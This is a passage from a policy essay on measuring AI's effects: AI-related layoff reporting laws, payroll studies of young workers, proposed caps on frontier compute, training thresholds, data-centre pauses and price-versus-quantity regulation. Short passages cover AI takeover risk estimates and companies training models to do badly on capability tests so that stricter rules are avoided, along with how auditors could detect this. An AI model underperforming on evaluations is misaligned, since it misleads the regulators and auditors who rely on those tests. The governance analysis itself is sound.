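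The 20,000-year figure holds only if failures are independent. If a shared fault, such as a flaw in software that all ten use, brings them down together once a decade, a total outage will happen at least that often. Diversification still helps in that case, but by a factor of ten instead of many thousands. Form3, one of the suppliers designated in November, reduces this risk by running its payment service on several clouds simultaneously, so that payments continue if one fails. Its customers are safer from a fault at Amazon but now depend on Form3, and the Treasury's decision to name it a critical supplier reflects that dependence.

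A supplier's size also makes supervision harder in one respect. Under DORA, the strongest sanction against a supplier that ignores its overseer is an order to financial firms to stop using it. Regulators could give that order for a supplier with 2% of the market, but giving it for one that most banks depend on would disrupt the services they are trying to protect, and the supplier knows this. The threat is credible only if the banks can leave within a reasonable time, so a regulator that prefers a few large suppliers has more reason to insist that banks test their exit plans.

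## Jobs lost to AI

A worker who loses his job loses his income and much of his bargaining power. This loss is one of the four harms, and a count of lost jobs seems to measure it without a proxy. In March 2025 New York became the first US state to attempt such a count, by adding a question to a form that employers already had to file.

### New York's empty checkbox

State and federal laws known as WARN Acts require larger American employers to give notice before mass layoffs. New York's version covers employers with 50 or more full-time employees, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. These employers must normally give 90 days' notice if a layoff affects at least 25 or 250 full-time employees, depending on the kind of layoff. The notice form now has a mandatory checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses.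 An employer who ticks it must also select the technology, such as AI or robots, as Gutstein and Uddin explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked the box, as a state labour department official confirmed to Bloomberg Law for *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). The companies included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI. The National Law Review points out that either AI contributed to none of these layoffs or employers didn't report that it had. The governor had wanted data on how technology affects workers, but the department can't tell from the forms which explanation is right.

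A true zero seems unlikely. The *Challenger Report* (2025), from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counts 54,694 US job cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. If only 1% of those cuts had been in New York, that would be about 550 jobs. Employers may have read the question narrowly. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can tell investors that AI was the reason and still honestly leave the box empty, because no machine took over the work. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), expects little from the checkbox until the state gives clear guidance on what counts.

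### Reporting laws and private counts

Other laws and bills ask employers for more detail.

| Law or bill | Status | What employers report |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology |
| California, SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in 2027 | Layoffs that automation caused "in whole or in substantial part", the job functions and the type of technology |
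| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, unsigned in late August | Yearly estimates of people displaced or hired because of AI, changed hours and unfilled positions |
| US, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 | Quarterly figures on layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs |
| US, Workforce Transparency Act | Introduced in the Senate | Whatever data companies volunteer |

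California employers will have to print "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of notices for layoffs in which AI played a "substantial" part, and the state will publish a summary every quarter, according to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. The employer still decides whether AI's part was substantial.

The Clarity Act would apply to major companies and federal agencies, and the US Labor Department would compile their figures into a public report, according to Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*. It was still a bill in early December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Workforce Transparency Act. That Act bars officials from drawing an "adverse inference" when a company declines to take part, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database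 on AI workforce impacts*. The companies that automate fastest could therefore stay out of the data without attracting suspicion.

Private firms already count layoffs by the reasons employers give in public. Giella reports that Challenger counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, 2.6 times the number a year earlier. These made up 21% of all announced cuts. AI's share rose even faster than the count, from about 5%, because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. The total was about 680,000 in those eleven months, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives 1,206,374 for all of 2025. If a law required a review once AI accounted for 15% of layoffs, a recovery in the rest of the economy could help trigger the review by reducing other layoffs.

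A second private count, by the company SkillSyncer, recorded 267 rounds of layoffs and more than 185,000 lost jobs by 1 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Employers cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of the rounds. Those rounds may account for more or less than 56% of the lost jobs, since rounds vary in size.

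### A firm that never lays anybody off

All these counts depend on somebody dismissing somebody. Displacement is broader:

displacement = work people would have had without AI − work they have with AI

Payroll records can supply the second quantity, but nobody can observe the first, because it depends on what the employer would have done without adopting AI. There is no record of a job that the employer would have advertised but never did.

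Suppose an insurance broker has 400 employees, of whom 40 leave each year. It used to replace all of them. After adopting AI it replaces only 15 a year, so after three years it has 325 employees. It also stops using 30 freelancers who checked documents, and drops a plan for a new team of 20.

| What changed in three years | Positions | In a layoff notice? | In the yearly report New York may require? |
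|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who left and were not replaced | 75 | No | Yes |
| Freelancers no longer used | 30 | No | Probably not |
| New positions never advertised | 20 | No | No |

The broker has 125 fewer positions than it would have had, though it hasn't laid anyone off. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), New York's bill covers jobs that a business previously filled and chose not to refill because of AI, so it would capture more than a layoff notice does. It would still miss the freelancers and the team that was never hired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, a drop that no employer had to give notice of.

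The figure of 125 is also less certain than it looks. If the broker lost a large client in the second year and would have cut 35 positions anyway, AI displaced only 90 people, but the payroll would look the same. If the broker uses its lower costs to win customers from a rival, the rival may have to dismiss 60 people. The rival would truthfully cite lost business in its layoff notice, although those jobs would have survived without the broker's AI. AI can also create jobs elsewhere, for instance when cheaper insurance leads people to buy more of it, and these jobs should be subtracted from the total.

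California also has a public tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, which include dismissals too small to require a layoff notice. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) notes that recent graduates can be missing from such data because they may not qualify for benefits or have a previous occupation to list on a claim. Hiring freezes also affect these graduates first.

### Comparing young workers in different jobs

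Economists try to estimate the missing quantity by comparing groups of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which pays wages on behalf of employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

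Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, so the data show no general loss of jobs.

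Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much as the rate in the least exposed jobs. If AI caused the gap, its main effect so far would not appear in layoff notices, which would make New York's count of zero less surprising.

The 19% gap compares young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of workers who lost their jobs to AI. Suppose each group has 1,000 young workers, and 50 who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups now number 950 and 1,050, a gap of almost 10%, although just as many people have jobs as before. Such shifts may explain part of the real gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed jobs offset most of the decline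 in the others. Young people as a group still did worse than the overall workforce.

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison while holding some of these differences constant. The figures below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

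| What the comparison holds constant | How far young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure is not statistically significant. It is hard to say whether to hold education constant. Doing so corrects an error if pandemic disruption to schools and colleges harmed graduates' prospects independently of AI, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. If a law required a review at a gap of ten points, this choice could determine whether a review took place, and economists could reasonably choose either option.

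National data show a weaker pattern. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-point estimate includes zero. The ADP sample has relatively many large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early descriptive signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

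### Remote work as a rival explanation

Most jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that studies of AI may have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, so employers may prefer somebody with experience.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires, mostly found through online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They mainly examined how the junior share of new hires changed after the pandemic in occupations with different exposure to AI and to remote work. In one version of the analysis, the junior share fell by 1.34 percentage points more in occupations whose AI exposure was one standard deviation higher. For remote work, the difference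 was 1.69 points. When they included both in the same calculation, which in effect compares occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in AI exposure, the difference fell to 0.41 points for AI but only to 1.42 for remote work.

Researchers found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring towards experienced people, compared with similar firms that hadn't. Separate research by the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

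The initial fall in junior hiring fits the timing of remote work better than that of AI, because it began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Remote work fits the later timing less well, because the ADP gap was still widening in mid-2026, years after the shift to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that by November 2022 exposed jobs had lost only what they had gained during the pandemic, and that the further fall of about 17 points came later.

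Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks could help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because their jobs are exposed to AI but hard to do from home. In the payroll data, young people fell behind in jobs like these too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since one team used payrolls and the other online profiles. The teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by job level.

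Remote work and AI probably both contributed, but these studies can't precisely separate their effects. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

A third comparison is between young graduates and other young people. Graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so if AI were driving unemployment, their unemployment should have risen more. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose over three years for both groups, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. This is reasonable evidence against a wave of unemployment among graduates, but weaker evidence against displacement, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed.

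### Hiding AI and blaming it

Employers have reasons to misreport in both directions. In *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), published by her company Onwards HR, Sarah Rodehorst sees a "real reputational risk" in attributing layoffs to AI. Doing so could also cost money. Under New York's plan, as SHRM described it, employers who named AI as the reason for mass layoffs would have had to give the workers access to training. A government should expect fewer employers to report AI layoffs if reporting them brings more obligations.

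Investors can give a company the opposite incentive. A chief executive who has hired too many people may prefer to announce that AI has made them unnecessary. Challenger itself attributes the technology industry's cuts in 2025 to a decade of over-hiring as well as the turn to AI. Suppose a company hired 800 more people than it needed and has automated the work of another 200. If it announces 1,000 cuts and gives AI as the reason, a count based on stated reasons will include 1,000 jobs lost to AI, five times the true number. Maruccia mentions a study of companies that dismissed people for AI-related reasons and then began to rehire them because the technology fell short. Some of those employers may have sincerely overestimated what it could do.

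An inspector can check how many people left a company, but it is much harder to check why. A practical test would be to compare a company's layoff notice with what it tells investors, much as researchers compared the two sets of records on content moderation. The comparison may be inconclusive. Oracle's annual report for 2026 disclosed that its workforce had shrunk from 162,000 to 141,000 but discussed AI in a separate passage, so a reader has to guess how many of the 21,000 jobs were lost because of AI.

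According to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*, a group of senators has asked the federal statistical agencies to add questions about AI to their regular surveys, including how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to it. Employers usually have less reason to distort a confidential survey than a public notice, but they would still have to guess how many people they would have hired without AI.

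The payroll comparison is much harder to game, because no single employer can noticeably change a gap that researchers calculate from millions of records. Employers who wanted to avoid a review would have to dispute the method instead, and they could raise many objections to its adjustment for education.

### Keeping the job and losing the say

Job counts track lost income fairly well, except when employers cut pay or hours, but they track lost bargaining power less well. Suppose an insurer employs 500 claims handlers and buys software that can settle most claims, but keeps everyone on at the same salary to check its work. A strike would once have stopped payments within a day, but the software could now keep paying most claims for weeks, so the union has lost its strongest threat even though every job still exists. The handlers have also lost much of their say over who gets paid, since they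 now mostly confirm what the software proposes.

This could be the more common case. Experts cited in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work, and that mass unemployment is less likely. A register of lost jobs would then list few losses even if AI gained much more influence over decisions. It also wouldn't record whether the insurer and its competitors all use the same model.

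Junior hiring is more useful as a warning that AI adoption may become irreversible. Lambert and Schindler point out that a lasting fall in early-career jobs reduces the later supply of experienced workers. Fewer people could then take the work back from AI, as in the example of the colonoscopy doctors. This is true whether AI, remote work or high interest rates kept the beginners out, so a regulator who cares about that supply can count beginners without settling why there are fewer of them. Payrolls already record age and starting dates, but a firm could meet a quota by hiring young people who only run errands.

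### Notice, reports and payment, but no cap

None of these laws and bills limits how many jobs employers may replace with AI. SB 951 leaves California's notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so an employer who files the right notice may automate any number of jobs. The Minneapolis plan to put a person in every robotaxi comes closer to a limit because it would in effect set a minimum number of jobs in one occupation. An inspector could easily check compliance by looking for the driver. A general cap on displacement would require an estimate of how many jobs would have existed without AI. The insurance broker could put that number at 90 or 125, or far lower if it argued that business was about to decline anyway.

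A tax on displacement has the same difficulty, because the state would have to establish how many workers each company had replaced, and each company would have a reason to report none. The first version of New York's AI Labor Information Act, from 2025, would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go.

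Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a federal bill, would tax large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net for people who lose work. Because the tax would fall on the industry instead of the individual employer, the government could collect it without proving that AI took a particular job. The government would still have to decide who qualifies for help, but it could avoid having to prove cause there too by helping everyone who is out of work.

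## Computing power and electricity

Either computing power or electricity could serve as a proxy for the amount of AI activity, because nearly everything AI does uses both. Both are also easier to measure than the number of jobs AI has replaced, which nobody can look up. A data centre's electricity meter shows how much power the site uses, and AI companies keep close track of their chips because they are expensive and scarce.

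Most proposals of this kind are meant to slow the development of more capable AI. The letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 didn't say what a government should limit to do this. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests four possibilities: all improvement of the most capable models, the way companies divide their computing power, the models they use for research, and risk itself. The paper's main aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from people.

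### Four things a government could limit

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models (the most capable ones), including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use their computing power only for inference (running finished models to answer requests) for outside customers. Chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. Auditors inside the companies could check this fairly easily, because any training run would break the rule. But the AI Futures Project concedes that a company might generate training data for later use, and that engineers would keep making inference more efficient. It sees the pause as a stopgap until training can resume under a better rule.

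A longer-lasting rule could divide the computing power by use. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would compare the declared uses with the real ones. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough.

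A company could get around the customer share with a friendly customer's help. The customer pays to run the company's model, has it produce and grade millions of practice problems, and sells them back as training data. This would count as ordinary inference for a client, though it serves the company's own research. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

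The publication requirement avoids the weakness of Anthropic's 14-day wait, under which the company decides which work counts as safety. A company could still spend the 25% on making its models more capable, but it would fund all of the work and its competitors could copy the results. The AI Futures Project admits that publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies won't want to test their secret algorithms in experiments they have to publish. The group would allow some exceptions and start with a share of 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies misused all of it. In its modelling, the published research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective share for capability research is about 10%.

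A fixed share also allows more chips as a company's total grows. For a company with a million chips, 5% is 50,000. If it has four million two years later, the same rule allows 200,000.

The AI Futures Project's own main criticism is that a constant share gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels. Time is more valuable later, when haste is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. Suppose that at full speed companies need 12 months to build AI that can do all programming, and then only two more to build AI that outperforms the top human experts, because by then AI does most of the research. If the rule makes both stages take three times as long, it adds 24 months to the first stage but only four to the second.

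To correct for this, the government could measure capability and adjust the shares. It could use, for example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests to avoid a stricter share. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

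A government could instead restrict which models companies use for AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule has more effect the faster AI improves. If capability doubles every nine months, researchers must use models half as capable as the newest ones. If it doubles every three months, their models are an eighth as capable. Compared with fixed shares of computing power, the rule would therefore allow faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Like IFP's conditional rule, it may be acceptable to people who doubt that AI research will accelerate much.

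To enforce the age limit, auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted testing, monitoring and safety work, a company could describe other research as one of these. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A company might also keep improving an old model and claim that its training had finished long ago. The AI Futures Project says it hasn't examined limits on research models as deeply as its main recommendations.

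The most ambitious option is to limit risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of these estimates. In the AI Futures Project's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. For three companies, that 40% works out at roughly 1% per company per month.

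The monthly figure depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risks are independent,

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏᵐ

where r is each company's monthly risk, k is the number of companies and m is the number of months. Three companies at 1% reach a total of 40% after 17 months. If regulation stretched the dangerous period to three years and the monthly limit stayed at 1%, the total would reach 66%. Capping the rate therefore doesn't cap the total unless the limit falls as the period grows.

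The AI Futures Project calls 1% "enormously high", since US aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It also thinks companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve. A company could evade the limit without falsifying anything by persuading the assessors that its models are safe. A biased estimate is hard to expose because it rests on judgment, and a government could use one to punish a company it disliked. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was very uncertain, and an estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened would probably be more uncertain.

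### Slower research and faster adoption

These rules all target the development of stronger AI, and none limits how many hospitals, banks and agencies use existing AI. Reserving computing power for customers could even speed up adoption.

Suppose an AI company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them to serve customers. If a cap on research requires it to raise that share to 70%, it could move 30,000 chips from research to customers. It would then have 75% more capacity to sell and would probably cut prices to fill it. A benefits agency that had found AI too expensive for routine claims might start using it, in which case the cap would have raised the agency's delegation share. The company could instead keep serving customers with 40,000 chips and sell about 43,000 of the others, because 40,000 is 70% of roughly 57,000. But the buyers would presumably use those chips for AI too.

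This may be a good trade for someone who mainly fears a sudden loss of control over very capable AI. It is less attractive to someone with the fears described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which don't depend on a sudden jump in capability. That person might still welcome slower development because it gives institutions more time to adapt to each generation of models. But they would also want a separate rule on how institutions use the models.

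### Limits on training

Some treaty proposals limit the computing power used to train a single model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

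Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can estimate what it could train:

training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 1,000 chips reach the monitoring threshold in less than three hours and the ban threshold in less than 12 days. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that used about four times the permitted amount of computation.

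Scher and colleagues consider such limits verifiable because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and check whether their owners use them for training or inference. But better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and their agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. Such research is harder to monitor than chips, and they would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

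Developers can also make a system more capable after training the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". The model can use more computing power for each answer, work with tools and other models, or draw on data that its original developer never had. For example, a new way of using extra computing power let the small model Qwen3-4B perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.

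Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, mainly criticise rules that rely on assessing a model before its release. They want to keep existing safeguards and add others. Their argument also weakens the case for training-compute thresholds, because many of the capability gains they describe need little or no further training. A model can stay below the threshold and still become dangerous once somebody builds a better system around it.

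Some effects of AI, such as algorithmic monoculture, arise only when many people use it. A threshold on training compute doesn't limit how widely a model is used. A model that took 10²³ FLOP to train is equally legal whether one laboratory uses it or every benefits agency in the country depends on it.

### Data-centre pauses in Texas and New York

Limits based on electricity already exist, though governments introduced them to solve other problems. On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the state's main grid, and said none could go ahead until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives grid reliability as a reason. ERCOT, which runs the grid, had received requests for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand. About 90%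 of the new requests came from data centres. Abbott also wanted details of their tax breaks, their water use and their effects on neighbours.

Three weeks earlier, New York Governor Kathy Hochul had paused state environmental permits for large data centres because of concerns about electricity bills, water and noise, according to KIRO 7's *New York won't build big data centers for a year*. The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental study. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that her order sets no deadline.

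| | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the state paused | Grid connections and, for eight weeks, environmental permits | State environmental permits |
| Size of data centre | 75 megawatts or more for permission to start drawing power | 50 megawatts or more |
| Main concerns | Grid reliability, water, subsidies, neighbours | Electricity bills, water, noise |
| What the pause leaves out | Sites with their own power supply, areas outside the main grid | Local permits, sites mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing |
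| Position in late November 2026 | No public sign that the grid pause has ended | A stricter bill awaits the governor's decision |

New York's exemptions include Empire AI, a research consortium (MeriTalk, *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*). The legislature's bill would lower the limit to 20 megawatts (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Governor Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

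These pauses apply to data centres that haven't been built yet, but a meter can measure only those already running. The Texan total of 474 gigawatts counts requests, and many of the projects will never be built. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT sorted the projects in September. It put 204, with a combined demand of 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373, which had requested 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study. A review triggered by the total requested would have been based largely on speculative plans.

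Basic facts about existing sites were hard to get. Neither the state nor the federal government has a database of data centres (KETR, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). Texas regulators had asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). After Abbott threatened to deny connections, 93% of 465 projects answered ERCOT's questions (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The two surveys covered different groups, but the threat probably explains much of the improvement. Regulators are far more likely to get data when they can withhold something companies need.

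Companies could avoid the Texas pause by building their own power plants, as some already do, or by choosing a place such as El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid. A developer might also avoid it by splitting a 140-megawatt project into two 70-megawatt sites, unless regulators counted them as one. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays and that many other projects were not covered.

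The state's automated filing system also undermined the pause on environmental permits. Campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits related to data centres were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down the system and required paper applications so that staff could review each one.

The industry's main objection in New York was that investment would go to other states. If so, New York would lose jobs and tax revenue without using any less AI, because a hospital in Buffalo can use a model that runs in Virginia. The state's order can still protect local water supplies and electricity bills, which is what Hochul wanted. But the order limits where companies run AI and has little influence on how much people in New York delegate to AI.

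### Video clips and benefit claims

A national cap would at least stop companies from avoiding the limit by moving to another state. But AI's electricity use is a poor measure of its influence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that generating a short video clip takes one kilowatt-hour and deciding a benefit claim takes a thousandth of that. In an hour, a 50-megawatt data centre uses 50,000 kilowatt-hours, enough for 50,000 clips or 50 million decisions. The benefits agency whose software makes 8,000 decisions would need only eight kilowatt-hours a month. If a cap made electricity scarce, AI companies would probably serve the customers who gained most from each kilowatt-hour. The agency would easily outbid people who make clips for fun, because eight kilowatt-hours save it hundreds of hours of a caseworker's time. The cap would then reduce the number of videos but barely affect the delegated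 decisions.

A fixed cap would also allow more decisions as efficiency improved. If the energy needed for each decision fell by 30% a year, the same electricity would power about six times as many decisions after five years. Regulators could tighten the cap to match, but they would first have to measure the average energy per decision, so they would still need to count decisions. Electricity use can also rise without any further delegation. If the agency switches to a model that reasons for longer before it answers, deciding the same 8,000 claims may use ten times as much energy.

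The other harms are no easier to detect from electricity use. Ten data centres that each use 50 megawatts could be running ten different models or ten copies of one model. Their meters would show the same total whether people checked every answer or none.

Electricity data are more useful for checking what companies report about their chips. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to find undeclared chips. If a chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, a site that uses 90 megawatts can power about 60,000 chips. An owner who has declared only 20,000 should have to explain the difference. The check works only if the law also requires companies to report the power they generate themselves, which the grid operator's meters may miss.

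## Caps, floors and triggers for review

Once a regulator can count something, such as the chips at a site, lawmakers still have to decide what happens when the count reaches a certain level. They could forbid any further increase or require a review. They could also charge for each unit instead of setting a limit, which many economists would suggest first.

### A fixed quantity or a price

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares two ways to control an activity. A regulator can order a certain amount of it, or set a price and let each organisation choose the amount. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every quantity there is a price that produces it. If the regulator is unsure what compliance costs, fixing the quantity leaves the cost uncertain, while fixing the price leaves the quantity uncertain.

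Suppose a government wants people to check AI decisions about benefits. It can require agencies to review 100,000 files a month or charge them €10 for every file they leave unreviewed. At 100,000 files, it expects one more review to cost €10 and to be worth €10 to the public. The true cost is equally likely to be €2 higher or €2 lower. The cost of one more review also rises by 10 cents for every additional thousand files, because agencies have to pay overtime. Under the charge, agencies review files until the next one would cost more than €10. They stop at 80,000 if costs are higher than expected and at 120,000 if they are lower.

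Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of the price over the fixed quantity:

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here σ is the typical error in the estimated cost of one more review (€2), and C″ is how fast that cost rises (€0.10 per thousand files). B″ is how fast the value of one more review changes. It is negative because each review is worth less than the one before.

If the value falls by 30 cents per thousand files, Δ is −60 + 20 = −40, so the fixed quantity is better by €40,000 a month. The value might change this fast near the point where unreviewed errors start to overwhelm the appeals system. If it falls by only 5 cents, Δ is −10 + 20 = 10, so the charge is better by €10,000 a month. In general, the fixed quantity is better when the value of one more unit changes faster than its cost. One of Weitzman's examples of this is pollution near the level that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

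There is a stronger case for a price when many organisations with different costs have to comply, because those that can review files cheaply then review more of them. The government could get the same advantage under a fixed total by letting agencies trade their obligations. But a price also requires a running count of whatever it applies to, and for AI decisions that would take an agreed definition, which content moderation still lacks. Weitzman notes that a simple pass-or-fail test can be much cheaper than keeping such a count.

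### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

A sudden rise in harm favours a fixed quantity only if the regulator knows roughly where the rise begins. Suppose society loses €100 million once AI makes more than a certain share of decisions, and this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 90%. Within that range, each additional percentage point has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, so the expected loss is €2 million per point. Expected harm therefore rises in a straight line, so B″ is zero and the formula favours a price, even though the actual harm would come all at once.

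Weitzman nevertheless thought that planners who are unsure about the curves themselves would often prefer a fixed quantity, because it better avoids very bad mistakes. In the benefits example, suppose the cost of a review rises by only 1 cent per thousand files instead of 10. If reviews then cost €2 more than expected, even the first one costs €11, so agencies pay the €10 charge and review nothing. If 100,000 reviews were required, they would still take place, at a higher cost.

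The choice therefore depends partly on whether the regulator wants to limit the average loss or the worst one. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026), which reuses Weitzman's title, analyzes how to limit the worst loss. The regulator may use any schedule of charges and knows the average harm per unit, but doesn't know whose use causes it. The best rule is then a ceiling on each user's use, with no charge below it. For activities that benefit others, the best rule is a floor.

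For example, nine hospitals each delegate 1,000 decisions a month to AI, and a tenth hospital delegates 11,000. The average harm per decision is €1, with each hospital counted equally. If all ten do the same harm per decision, the total harm is €20,000 a month. But if only the tenth does any harm, it does €10 per decision, or €110,000 in total. A ceiling of 5,000 decisions per hospital reduces this worst case to €50,000. Kang finds that a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best if the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per decision, perhaps because they have better controls.

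Kang's ceiling applies to each user, so the total can still grow as more hospitals adopt AI. The regulator also needs to know the average harm, which is unknown for most kinds of delegation to AI.

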